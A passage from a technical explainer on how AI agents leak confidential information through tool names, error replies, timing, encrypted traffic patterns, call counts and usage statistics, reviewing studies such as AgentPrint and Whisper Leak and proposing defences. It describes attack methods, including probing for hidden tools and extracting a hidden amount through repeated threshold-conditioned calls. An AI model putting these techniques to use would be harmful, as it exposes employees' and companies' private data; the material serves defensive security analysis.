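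Both attacks require the victim to use a tool that the attacker controls. This adds another tool in the same catalogue to the five observers in Ana's example. Cleaning the logs or hiding names from the network wouldn't stop this tool from seeing the names, because the model sends them to it.

### Testing whether a hidden tool exists

A caller can also test for tools one at a time by guessing names and comparing the replies. Under MCP, the reply depends on why the call failed:

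| Reason for failure | Usual reply | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| No tool has that name | Protocol error −32602, "Unknown tool" | The guess was wrong |
| The caller lacks permission | HTTP status 403, `insufficient_scope`, and the permission needed | The tool exists, and which permission opens it |
| The arguments are invalid | A tool result marked as an error, with an explanation | The tool exists, the caller may use it, and how to correct the call |

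Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends the reply about permission to help an honest client request the access it needs. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a real case in which an agent with permission to read employee records tried to call `update_employee_mood`. The server refused and named the missing permission, `employees:write`. That refusal confirmed that the company had a tool for recording employees' moods.

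Filtering the catalogue by permission doesn't prevent this test. A server can leave `legal_hold_search_berlin` out of Ana's list and still return "forbidden" if she calls it by name. Tool names follow conventions, so someone who has seen `legal_hold_search_london` could guess the Berlin name from a list of the company's offices.

Only someone who can send calls can run the test. This includes an employee or contractor with a valid credential and an attacker who has taken control of an agent. A network operator or log reader can only watch the calls that others make.

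Permission names can leak even earlier, before a client has a credential. When a client connects without one, Model Context Protocol recommends that the server's reply include the permissions needed for access. The server also publishes a metadata file that may list supported permissions. A permission called `berlin-investigation:read` could therefore reveal the investigation to someone with no account. The server doesn't have to list every permission in the file, and a broad name such as `files:read` reveals much less.

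#### The same problem on the web

Web developers have long dealt with the same problem. The HTTP standard allows a server to answer 404, "Not Found", instead of 403, "Forbidden", to hide that a page exists. The code-hosting site GitHub does this for private projects, so someone without access gets the same answer whether a project is private or doesn't exist.

MITRE's *CWE-204*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls the general fault an "observable response discrepancy". A product has this fault when differences in its replies reveal internal information to someone who shouldn't have it. CVE Find's *CWE-204 Detail* (2006) reproduces the standard example, a login page that gives one message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password, so an attacker can collect valid usernames.

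A reply's status code and response time can reveal whether a tool exists, even when its wording doesn't. If "forbidden" and "unknown" replies have the same text but different status codes, a script can tell them apart immediately. If the codes also match, response times can still differ. GCVE's *Observable Response Discrepancy* includes a 2023 flaw in Piccolo, a database library, that let attackers identify usernames by timing its login function. Such flaws typically arise when a program runs a slow password check only for accounts that exist.

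A tool server can develop the same flaw if it rejects unknown names at once but checks permissions for real ones. Suppose that the permission check adds 4 milliseconds and that ordinary network delays vary with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. One call tells the caller almost nothing. If the caller averages n calls to a guessed name and n calls to a name that certainly doesn't exist, the standard error of the difference is

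20 × √(2/n) milliseconds.

The 4-millisecond gap equals three standard errors when n is 450. At 60 calls a minute, testing one name takes seven and a half minutes. The comparison calls take another seven and a half, but the caller needs to make them only once. MCP requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, which slows the test but doesn't remove the timing difference.

#### Giving the same refusal

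The simplest way to make the replies match is to look up each name only among the tools that the caller may use. For Ana, `legal_hold_search_berlin` and a made-up name are then both missing from the list, and the same code rejects them, so the wording and status code match and the response times should be nearly identical. A server that first finds the tool in the full catalogue and then disguises the refusal has to match each of these separately.

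Other machines that handle the request must not reply differently from the server. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that, since July, a firewall can block a particular tool by matching its name in the request's header. If the firewall returns its own "blocked" page for `legal_hold_search_berlin` while the server answers "unknown tool" to every other guess, the difference reveals that the tool exists.

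With uniform refusals, legitimate users' agents no longer learn which permission to request, and support staff can't easily tell a missing permission from a misspelled name. A company can limit these problems by using uniform refusals only for tools whose existence is confidential and keeping informative refusals for tools that employees may know about and request.

### Whether names are worth hiding

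A security engineer might object that names aren't secrets. If the permission checks work, knowing that `legal_hold_search_berlin` exists doesn't let Ana search the files. If they don't, hiding the name only delays an attacker who can guess it or trick the agent into revealing it. Time spent renaming tools might be better spent on the checks.

This objection is correct about access. A company should never rely on an obscure name to protect a tool, and it gains little by hiding `search_docs`. But permission checks protect only the documents behind the Berlin tool, and Ana can learn from the tool's name that there is a Berlin matter without opening a file. The reason to hide a name is therefore that it discloses something confidential, which most tool names don't.

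Knowing that a tool exists can also help an attacker choose a target. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ToolSiphon, an attack that tries to reconstruct the documents behind a particular tool by sending ordinary queries to a public agent. The attack is harder because the agent may choose a different tool and may shorten the question when it writes the tool's arguments. An attacker who knows what the tool is for could presumably word questions so that the agent chooses it more often. Restricting what the agent may retrieve would still protect better against this attack than renaming the tool.

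Hiding tool names has another drawback when the person they are hidden from has a legitimate interest in what they reveal. Ana learned from her catalogue that her employer scores absence risk. Renaming `absence_risk_score` to `metric_4` would spare the employer an awkward question, but Ana would know less about how the company uses her data.

### Omitting, renaming and aliasing

A company that does want to hide a name has three main options. It can omit the tool from a user's catalogue, which also raises the question of which tools the agent needs (see "Giving the agent fewer tools"). It can give the tool a neutral name on the server. Or it can use a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that controls the list and forwards calls. The gateway keeps an alias table, shows the agent one name and sends another to the server:

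```text
Name shown to the agent    Name sent to the server
matter_search_3            legal_hold_search_berlin
trial_data_2               falcon2_trial_results
```

The options protect against different observers:

| Observer | Tool omitted from the user's list | Neutral name on the server | Alias in the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's user | Can't see the tool; can still test for it unless refusals match | Sees the neutral name, but may learn the purpose from the description or the agent | Sees the alias, with the same limits |
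| Reader of the agent's log | Sees no successful calls by this user | Sees the neutral name | Sees the alias |
| Reader of the gateway's log | Sees no successful calls by this user | Sees the neutral name | May see both names |
| Tool provider | Receives no calls from this user, but still runs the tool for others | Knows what its tool does | Sees the original name |
| Another tool in the catalogue | Can't obtain the name from this agent | Can obtain the neutral name and description | Can obtain the alias and description |

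A network operator can't read tool names under TLS in any of these cases, but omitting a tool may remove some of the traffic the operator sees. Renaming a tool also offers little protection from someone who can read the rest of the call, as Mohammadi and colleagues showed in a test with placeholder names.

Omitting a tool is the only one of these options that can reliably hide it from the agent's own user. The model needs a description of what each tool does, and a user can ask for that description. If a tool is described as "Search documents under legal hold in the Berlin investigation", the alias `matter_search_3` keeps the matter out of a log that records only tool names, but Ben could still learn of it by asking the agent.

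A neutral name can convey a tool's general purpose without the confidential detail. For example, a model can recognise `matter_search` as a legal search. The company can put the case in an argument, such as `matter="berlin"`, so that one tool serves every case. This helps if the logs omit arguments, but the provider still receives the value. The developer also has to avoid marking that argument for copying into a header.

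An alias gateway has to translate the tool name in both the header and the body, because Model Context Protocol requires servers to check that the two match. It also has to translate names in error messages, or the first failed call will return `legal_hold_search_berlin` to the agent. The alias table becomes a confidential document, since anyone who has it can decode the logs.

Fixed aliases become easier to interpret over time. Someone who reads the logs for months may work out what `matter_search_3` does from who calls it and when. Changing the aliases often would make this harder, but each change would also alter the prompt. Model providers can reuse their processing of an unchanged prompt, so the company would lose some of that saving each time.

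Some products already support renaming tools, though sometimes for other reasons. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* recommends its name-customisation feature for tools whose names exceed 64 characters, because Claude rejects a server that offers such a tool. The same feature could replace a revealing name, provided the company also checks the description, schema and error messages.

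It is uncertain how much uninformative tool names hurt an agent's performance. Adobe warns that names such as `run`, `process` and `do_action` lead agents to choose the wrong tool, and suggests specific ones such as `run_monthly_report`. This is practical advice rather than a measured result, and there seems to be no published test of how often a model chooses wrongly when the name is uninformative but the description is clear. The description may make up for a vague name, but with twenty aliases from `lookup_1` to `lookup_20`, the model would have to rely entirely on the descriptions. A company can measure the effect on its own agent by running the same tasks with the original names and with the aliases, then comparing how often the model picks the right tool.

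## Timing and traffic patterns

In Mohammadi and colleagues' simulated tasks, a network operator guessed topics no better than chance. Real traffic gives an observer more information. Its pattern of pauses depends on the agent's tools, and some agents contact so many websites that the list of sites reveals the user's question.

The operator can record different information depending on which connection it watches. An agent may communicate with its user, its language model, and outside tools and websites. Researchers have attacked each connection in separate studies with different assumptions.

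### How a tool call shapes encrypted traffic

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but hardly changes their length. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), modern TLS preserves sizes almost exactly:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C,

where C is a small constant. An observer can therefore measure roughly how much text the service sends at each moment.

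A tool call interrupts the stream, and the user's connection goes nearly quiet until the tool returns a result. A burst of packets follows, and its size depends on the result. A leave balance takes up a few hundred bytes, while an image may take up a megabyte. The length of the pause depends on the tool, since a database lookup usually takes less time than generating an image.

An observer can see this pattern without seeing the call itself. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and publish. OpenAI's servers run the tools for these agents, so an eavesdropper near the user sees only the connection between those servers and the user's browser. Even there, six kinds of task looked different:

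| Task | Pattern in the encrypted traffic |
|---|---|
| Conversation without tools | A fairly even flow |
| Web search | One burst during the search and another during the summary |
| Literature search through a fast outside service | A quick call, then a long flow of text |
| Diagram from a slow outside service | Some text, a long pause, then several requests from the browser |
| Writing and running code | A long exchange in several steps |
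| Image generation | Some text, a wait, then a large burst |

To let a program compare such patterns, Zhang and colleagues divided each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time. For each slice j and each direction d (to or from the user), they calculated two quantities:

- N<sub>d</sub>(j), the number of packets sent in that direction during the slice
- B<sub>d</sub>(j), the total size of those packets in bytes

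In an invented recording of Ana's question about parental leave, with slices of one second, these quantities might look like this:

| Second | Packets from Ana | Bytes from Ana | Packets to Ana | Bytes to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 900 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 12 | 1,700 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 80 | 25 | 3,600 |
| 8 | 1 | 80 | 24 | 3,500 |

The agent writes that it will check a user's balance, waits four seconds for the personnel-software vendor to respond, and then answers. Packet counts alone would miss some differences, such as that between text and an image. The 25 packets of text in second 7 contain 3,600 bytes, but 25 full packets of an image would contain about 36,000.

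Each recording becomes a table of 7,200 numbers, covering two quantities in two directions across 1,800 slices. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise local patterns in its input, to match these tables to labels. Researchers call this kind of recognition traffic fingerprinting, and Zhang and colleagues named their attack AgentPrint.

### Recognising one agent among fifty

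The researchers chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, excluding any that behaved like plain ChatGPT. They generated 150 prompts for each agent, partly by asking the agent what it could do and having it write example requests. An automated browser on rented servers in Singapore submitted the prompts while another program recorded the packets. This gave 7,311 usable recordings.

They measured success with the F1 score. For each agent, precision (P) is the share of recordings labelled as that agent that really came from it, and recall (R) is the share of that agent's recordings that the classifier found. The score combines them:

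F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

AgentPrint's average F1 across the 50 agents was 0.866. It identified the right agent for 86.7% of recordings, compared with about 2% for random guessing. The researchers also tested whether it could recognise five kinds of behaviour: calling an outside service, analysing a document, producing an image, sending the user to another site, and writing plain text. The main text gives an F1 of 0.924 for this test, but the appendix gives 0.889 without explaining the difference.

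The identity score of 0.866 comes from the most favourable of four settings:

| Connections that the observer sees | Only the 50 agents | Other agents as well |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to agent service | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All of the browser's connections | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The second row includes sites that the page loads and sites that the user visits from a link in the answer. When an answer contained links, the automated browser clicked on one of them half of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to distinctive visits of this kind. For a user who rarely clicks on links, the first row is probably a better guide.

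The scores also depend on people using each agent for its special purpose. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger those functions and discarded short conversations that used no tool. If someone asks an email-writing agent a casual health question, the agent may answer in text, and its traffic then looks much like any other agent's. Even in this selected data, AgentPrint performed worst on general-purpose agents that mainly produce text.

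### From agents to occupations

An observer who knows which agents someone uses may be able to infer something about that person. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to assess what using each of 12,432 GPTs would reveal or suggest about the user, based on the GPT's name and description. The model flagged 10,001 for occupation, 456 for health and 110 for political orientation. No one checked these assessments against real users.

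The researchers then tried to infer occupations from a person's whole set of agents. They used O*NET, a US government database that divides 923 occupations into work activities. A language model marked which activities each agent could help with. From the overlap, the researchers calculated a score R for every combination of agent and occupational group, which is positive when the agent fits that group better than agents in general do. If a person's most-used agents are a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>3</sub> and so on, the total for group c is

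αR(a<sub>1</sub>, c) + α(1 − α)R(a<sub>2</sub>, c) + α(1 − α)<sup>2</sup>R(a<sub>3</sub>, c) + …

The constant α, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to agents further down the list. The group with the highest total is the first guess.

The right group was among the first three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real ones. The simulated users were in occupations where language models can help with much of the work. Zhang and colleagues describe 12 groups, so three random guesses would include the right one 25% of the time. Their results list only 11, which would raise that to 27%.

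The 49 participants, recruited through the survey site Prolific, looked at descriptions of 55 agents, picked those they would probably use at work and ranked their top five. The researchers then randomly altered these rankings to imitate AgentPrint's mistakes. No one captured the participants' traffic, so the 69.1% measures how well stated preferences predict an occupation when some of the agents in the ranking are wrong.

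Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. Of the 49 participants, 33 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers, so naming those three groups every time would have been right for 67% of them, almost as often as the attack. The attack's first guess is stronger evidence because it was correct 46.3% of the time, while always guessing "manager" would have been correct 27% of the time (13 of 49).

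Always naming the three largest groups would have succeeded for 52% of the simulated users, so 73.9% is a clear improvement. But language models created these users by generating a workday for each occupation and choosing agents to suit it. A language model was also used to determine what the agents were useful for, so shared assumptions about each job may have made the matching easier than it would be with real people. When the researchers included all 923 occupations, the success rate fell to 58.9%, mainly because the attack rarely identified machine operators and machinists.

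### What a research agent's destinations reveal

A research agent that runs on the user's computer or a company's server exposes its web connections. It searches and opens pages repeatedly until it has enough material for a report. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the user's prompt from the sites such an agent visited.

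Their attack works only if the observer can see domain names. Before a computer contacts a site, it looks up the site's address through the Domain Name System (DNS), often without encryption. The opening message of a TLS connection also usually contains the site's name in plain text. Encrypted DNS protects the lookup, and an extension called Encrypted Client Hello protects the name in the opening message. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user had neither and wasn't using a VPN or the anonymity network Tor, and that the observer could record the whole session.

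Research agents reportedly visit 70–140 domains per query, but the upper figure is probably too high. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, visited an average of 65–78 domains per prompt, depending on the set of prompts. A separate test found an average of 144, but this appears to cover all 21–35 prompts from one simulated user rather than a single prompt. Visiting even 70 domains in a short period is unlike ordinary browsing, so the agent's activity is easy to pick out.

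For the main test, the researchers took 60 prompts from a public collection for evaluating search engines and held back 20 of them as targets for the attack. They showed OpenAI's language model GPT-4o five lists of domains, each with the prompt that had produced it. They then gave it a new list and asked it to write the missing prompt.

A reconstruction can reveal what a user wants without repeating the user's words. Jeong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4, another OpenAI model, describe each prompt by its intent, the type of source it called for and its subject. GPT-4 then compared the original with the reconstruction on four scales from 0 to 1:

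| Scale | What it compares | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The task, such as comparing or planning | 0.770 |
| Domain type | The kind of source, such as a travel site or a health database | 0.735 |
| Meaning | The people, places or things in the prompt | 0.520 |
| Specificity | How closely the levels of detail agree | 0.640 |

The headline claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of a prompt's functional and domain knowledge refers to the first two averages, not to the share of prompts recovered. In an example that Jeong and colleagues would count as a success, the original prompt is a request to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain, and the reconstruction is a question about how work visas differ across southern Europe. An observer would learn from the reconstruction that the user is interested in working abroad and roughly where, but not which two countries or which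 type of visa.

For comparison with these averages, GPT-4o still scored 0.345 for function and 0.410 for domain type when it saw only 2% of the domains, or one or two sites per prompt. Part of any score therefore reflects features that many research prompts share. With 20% of the domains, it scored 0.725 and 0.695, so an operator who misses most of the visits would score only a little lower.

The main result is also among the attack's best. On another set of prompts, the attack scored 0.585 and 0.615 against the same agent. The domain lists for GPT Researcher came from software logs, which are cleaner than captured traffic. Against AutoGen, an agent whose traces contained real packets along with adverts and trackers, the attack scored 0.565 and 0.625.

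Timing contributed little to this attack. Adding the time of each visit raised some scores slightly and lowered others, with the function score falling from 0.770 to 0.725. The leak comes from the destinations, which for a research agent are numerous and closely related to the question.

#### Inferring personal traits from a week of visits

In a second test, Jeong and colleagues used 35 synthetic personas, each with 32 known traits such as age, religion and employment status. GPT-4o wrote three to five prompts for each of seven sessions and worked five of the persona's traits into them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then guessed the traits from the domains in all the sessions.

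The researchers counted a trait as exposed if the guess scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. Most personas had 12–14 of their 32 traits exposed, and the highest count was 19. With only three sessions, the count was usually 6–10, so someone who observes a person for longer can learn more. AgentPrint's occupation test also found that an observer can learn more when more of a user's agents are visible.

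The adversary scored highest on health insurance, at 0.98, and veteran status, at 0.90. It could do well on both without seeing any traffic in a population where most people have insurance and few are veterans. It also often scored above 0.5 on traits that the prompts didn't deliberately include, but those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well a guess from population statistics would score.

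### Recognising what a team of agents is doing

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each of which sends requests to a language model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone watching those requests could recognise the type of task. The observer saw only the sizes, directions and times of packets, not domain names or addresses.

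The tasks fell into ten categories, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning, bug fixing and bargaining. Teams of two to five agents worked either in a star, where a central planner coordinated them, or in a graph, where every agent could communicate with every other. The researchers calculated 247 features of the traffic, many of them about bursts, which they define as unbroken runs of packets in one direction. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested it on tasks it had not seen, so it had to recognise contract analysis in general rather than a particular contract.

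| Traffic available to the observer | Correct, graph | Correct, star |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, all features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| All agents, timing and order but no sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| One agent only | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% |

Pouryousef and colleagues report accuracy of "up to 90.7%" in their abstract, higher than either result in this test. The lower rows may matter more to a company, because a network operator that sees only one office or one cloud provider may still recognise what the whole team is doing. The sequence of calls and pauses also reveals the category more than half the time, even without size information.

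The number of runs behind these results is unclear. The abstract gives 2,838 successful executions, while the method description gives 4,070, of which 3,970 had valid recordings. The design allows at most 4,500 runs (ten categories, 15 tasks per category, two arrangements and up to 15 repetitions), so either total is possible. The described filtering explains the 100 runs without valid recordings but not the much smaller number in the abstract.

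The test conditions are a larger concern. The researchers ran every agent on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on their own server. They recorded the traffic inside that machine, so it had none of the variable delays of the internet. A commercial service might also group its output differently. When they trained the classifier on one team arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An observer who doesn't know how a company's agents work together would therefore probably do much worse than the headline figure, though still better than chance.

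The classifier may also have learned to recognize the test sets. Several categories came from different public benchmarks, each with its own style of instructions, and the sizes of outgoing bursts and packets were among the most useful features. Another experiment in the same study shows how much differences between prompts can help a classifier. When the researchers sent single prompts to a model, request traffic alone identified the prompt's category 52% of the time, against 17% for guessing among the six categories. Summarization prompts, for example, are much longer than most of the others because they include the text to be summarized.

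The same experiment tested whether traffic reveals which model a service uses. Identifying one of ten equally likely models requires log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information. The sizes of response bursts, which reflect how a service divides its answer into pieces, supplied an estimated 3.02 bits. In a related test, a classifier using only burst features identified the model 94% of the time, compared with 67% for one using only timing features.

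### Chatbots and shared caches

Traffic patterns can reveal a topic even when no tool runs. McDonald and Bar Or tested this with 28 commercial chat models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and submitted each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. Their classifiers received only the sizes and times of the encrypted pieces of each answer. The area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision across all levels of recall) was above 98% for 17 of the models. Some providers have since added countermeasures (see "Padding, batching and decoy traffic").

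Another paper in Schneier on Security's collection concerns speculative decoding, in which a model guesses several words ahead and then checks them, much as an agent guesses ahead with a speculative tool call. Correctly guessed words arrive in larger groups, so the traffic shows where the model guessed well. When the model's output varied little, an observer who knew the 50 possible prompts could identify the right one more than 75% of the time.

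Shared caches can leak information through response times, even to an attacker who can't see anyone's traffic. Some model services store their processing of recent prompts, so they answer faster when a new prompt begins with the same text or has a similar meaning. McDonald and Bar Or describe experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker on the same server sent guesses and timed the replies. A fast reply indicated that another user had recently sent matching text. A tool catalogue might be a good target because it often comes near the start of every prompt and rarely changes. An attacker who could guess a company's catalogue word for word might confirm it this way, but only if the provider shares its cache between customers. The point about catalogues is an inference from how the caches work.

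### Rare topics and false alarms

Many of these results come from closed-world tests, in which every recording belongs to a class the adversary trained on. On a real network, an eavesdropper has to find the relevant sessions among many irrelevant ones. If relevant sessions are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 1 agent session in 1,000 concerns a sensitive matter. A classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are sensitive and the classifier detects 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary sessions. The share of alarms that are correct is

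90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%.

This share depends heavily on how common the sensitive sessions are and on the rate of false alarms. With detection still at 90%, it changes as follows:

| Sensitive sessions | Correct alarms if 1% of others are flagged | Correct alarms if 0.1% of others are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

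AgentPrint's open-world test doesn't settle the matter. Users had created about 755,000 GPTs by October 2024. The test included agents outside the 50 monitored ones, but Zhang and colleagues had only 428 recordings of those agents, compared with 7,311 of the monitored ones. They also assumed that the observer knew when a session began, and that the user communicated with one agent at a time and did nothing else online.

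McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. An adversary can set the classifier to flag only the conversations with the highest confidence scores. For 17 of the 28 models, every flag would be correct at settings that caught 5–20% of the money laundering conversations. The adversary would miss most of these conversations, but a few reliable flags might be enough for a government looking for someone to investigate.

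That projection goes further than the data allow. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test and none had caused an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/11,716, or 0.026%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms and an average of 0.05–0.2 correct ones, so only 2–7% of alarms would be correct. The true share could be anywhere from that low to 100%, and narrowing the range would require testing far more ordinary conversations.

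Low base rates protect people less when the observer already has a suspicion. If a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana is planning parental leave, a single alarm from the classifier in the example raises it to 91%.

Repeated observation also helps the observer. Suppose that 1 employee in 1,000 regularly uses an agent for a sensitive matter, and that the classifier flags two sessions from the same employee. If the classifier's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that this employee is using an agent for that matter. But the errors may not be independent, because a benefits adviser who looks up parental leave for other people could cause the same false alarm every day.

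### Finding unsanctioned agents

Companies can use similar signals to find agents that employees run without approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied this on a Windows computer. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service open while it runs commands, but package installers and administrators' scripts do too. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for the same program as the agent, connected to a non-AI service. Two simple rules that considered only behaviour flagged every twin in their test.

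The program Agent Detector also checks which service each process contacts, using a catalogue with 184 entries for language model services. In a test with 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, it flagged none of the workloads and found every agent in most of the five runs. The test ran on one computer and was too small to estimate how many false alarms a large company would get.

Unlike a network operator, Agent Detector can see which process opened a connection and can look for models that run locally and send no traffic. But it scans only once an hour. When an AI provider shares its network addresses with unrelated sites, the program has to find the provider's name in the computer's record of recent DNS lookups, which keeps the name for only one to five minutes. About one scan in three detected an agent that was active intermittently.

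## Call counts and usage statistics

The number of calls can disclose a private fact even when every call looks the same. If an agent makes one call for each item in a confidential file during a single run, the call count reveals how many items the file contains. A company can also disclose private facts by publishing monthly totals of its employees' agent use.

### One request for every item

In an invented example, Ben asks his agent to convert the settlement offers in the Berlin files from euros to dollars. The agent writes a short program and the runtime carries it out:

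```python
offers = legal_hold_search_berlin("settlement offers")
for offer in offers:
    rate = get_exchange_rate("EUR", "USD")
    save_private_note(offer.amount * rate)
```

An outside exchange-rate service receives the same two currency codes once for every offer, so 23 requests mean 23 offers. The requests don't show what the company is converting, but someone with access to the service's records who has heard about the Berlin case could guess. The requests contain nothing to redact, because `EUR` and `USD` aren't sensitive.

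Taint tracking doesn't help either. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), every piece of data has a label, such as a list of the people who may read it. When the agent combines a document open to A, B and C with one open to B, C and D, only B and C may read the result. Before each call, the runtime checks that everyone who can read the destination may also read every argument. The two currency codes are public constants, so all 23 calls pass the check.

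This check catches explicit flows, in which the agent copies confidential data, or something computed from it, into a call. The number of offers leaks through an implicit flow, in which confidential data determines which calls the agent makes or how many it makes.

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. It requires that if a given sequence of calls is run on two sets of stored data that differ only in their confidential parts, the public parts of the results are the same. The guarantee covers each sequence separately, so it doesn't limit what someone can learn from seeing which sequence the agent followed. For example, a run with 23 lookups and a run with five can both satisfy it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also leave timing and packet sizes out of their model.

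A stricter guarantee, noninterference, would require the public effects to be the same whatever the confidential data contained. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool with public effects after reading something confidential. Ben's agent could still comply by fetching the exchange rate before it opened the Berlin files. That order works whenever the agent knows in advance what outside information it will need.

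Coarser tracking would stop the loop, but it would also block other calls. If the language model reads the offers and then chooses each call itself, the basic planner in the same study marks everything the model writes, including `EUR`, as confidential. The check then blocks the exchange-rate lookup and any later outside search in that conversation.

FIDES, the more refined planner that Costa and colleagues propose, avoids this by putting confidential results into variables that the model can pass to tools but can't read. Whether it also hides counts depends on what the developer labels. If the whole list of offers is labeled confidential, FIDES stores it in one variable and the model can't see its length. If only the individual offers are labeled, the published algorithm creates a variable for each, so the model sees 23 variables in a conversation that is still treated as public. Developers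 should therefore label the list as well as its items.

### Caps, batches and rounding

Suppose an agent sends one request per offer, and the number of offers is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 32. An exact count then reveals log<sub>2</sub> 32 = 5 bits. The runtime could send extra requests to round the total up to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. An observer could then distinguish only six cases, which reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> 6 ≈ 2.6 bits on average. The actual average is lower because half of the possible counts (17 to 32) produce 32 requests.

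The table compares this with other methods:

| Method | Most a run can disclose on average | Average if all counts are equally likely | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per item | 5 bits | 5 bits | 16.5 |
| Stop after eight requests | 3 bits | 1.4 bits | 7.1 |
| Round up to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 2.6 bits | 1.9 bits | 21.3 |
| Batches of eight items | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.5 |
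| Always 32 requests | 0 bits | 0 bits | 32 |

Capping the number of calls damages the task most. With a limit of eight, three-quarters of the runs in this example would leave some offers unconverted, and an observer would still see the exact count for any file with fewer than eight offers. A high cap is more useful as a safeguard, because it stops a faulty or manipulated plan from encoding a very large value in its calls.

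Batching reduces the number of requests and how much call counts reveal, but the tool has to accept several items at once. The runtime also has to pad the last batch to full size. Otherwise the provider can count the items in it, and a network operator may be able to estimate their number from the size of the request.

Rounding up the number of requests works with tools that accept one item at a time. It raises the average number of requests by 29% here, and nearly doubles the number for a file with 17 offers. The extra requests must look like real ones (see "Padding, batching and decoy traffic"). They are unsuitable for tools that charge for each call or make changes.

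Rounding also protects less when the count changes slowly and the agent repeats the task. If the file gains at most one offer a day and the number of requests jumps from 16 to 32 overnight, an observer knows that there are now exactly 17 offers.

Ben's agent sends the same question every time, so it could ask once and reuse the answer, which would work better than any of these methods. A developer should look for such repetition before adding any disguise.

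In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose loop limits and batching, among other defences, for CaMeL, an agent security system. They test none of these, and their citation for CaMeL leads to a different paper. The comparison above is based on arithmetic, so measurements on working agents would be valuable.

### One bit from an error or an early stop

An agent can leak information through a single call. If Ben's agent looks up the exchange rate only when it finds an offer, the presence or absence of a request reveals whether it found one. A failed call can also leak information. If an internal tool returns an error for offers above a certain amount, and the agent then asks an outside service for help, the outside request reveals that the offer was above the limit.

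Whether an agent makes a given request reveals at most one bit per run on average, with the maximum when both outcomes are equally likely. If the agent makes the request in one run in 64, the average is only 0.12 bits.

Repetition makes this leak much more serious. Someone who can instruct the agent and watch the outside service could tell the agent to look up the rate only if the largest offer exceeds €512,000, then adjust the threshold and repeat. Each run halves the range, so ten runs can identify one amount among 1,024 possibilities.

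In FIDES, Costa and colleagues protect hidden data with a one-bit limit. An isolated language model without tools can inspect the data and return only true or false, and a policy may then allow the answer to influence a later call. But the limit applies to each answer, so 20 answers can carry 20 bits. A company that relies on this limit should also limit how many answers an agent can get about the same data.

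The security check can create a one-bit leak. In Costa and colleagues' design, the runtime aborts when a proposed call breaks the policy. Suppose an agent searches for an offer and then calls an outside service, and the search result is labelled confidential only if it contains an offer. The runtime then stops the agent only when there is an offer, so the missing call reveals that one exists. The developer can prevent this by labelling the result confidential whether or not the search finds an offer.

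For other errors and early stops, the usual remedy is to make both branches produce the same outside calls. The internal tool can return a structured result that contains either an answer or an error, and the agent can continue the same way in either case. This adds some unnecessary calls, and it works only if the later calls don't depend on the answer.

### Subtracting one total from another

The leaks described so far come from single runs, but companies also total calls over days or months for dashboards, billing and capacity planning. Monitoring software can do this without extra work by developers. For example, the monitoring vendor OpenObserve describes a component that turns records of individual calls into request rates, error rates and durations for each tool.

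Suppose that the nine people in Ben's team made 47 legal-hold searches in March. The dashboard has a filter for office location, and Ben is the only member of the team outside headquarters. With the filter set to headquarters, the total is 31. Anyone who can see both figures can calculate

47 − 31 = 16,

which is Ben's own number of searches. This is a differencing attack. Neither published total concerns a single person, but the difference does.

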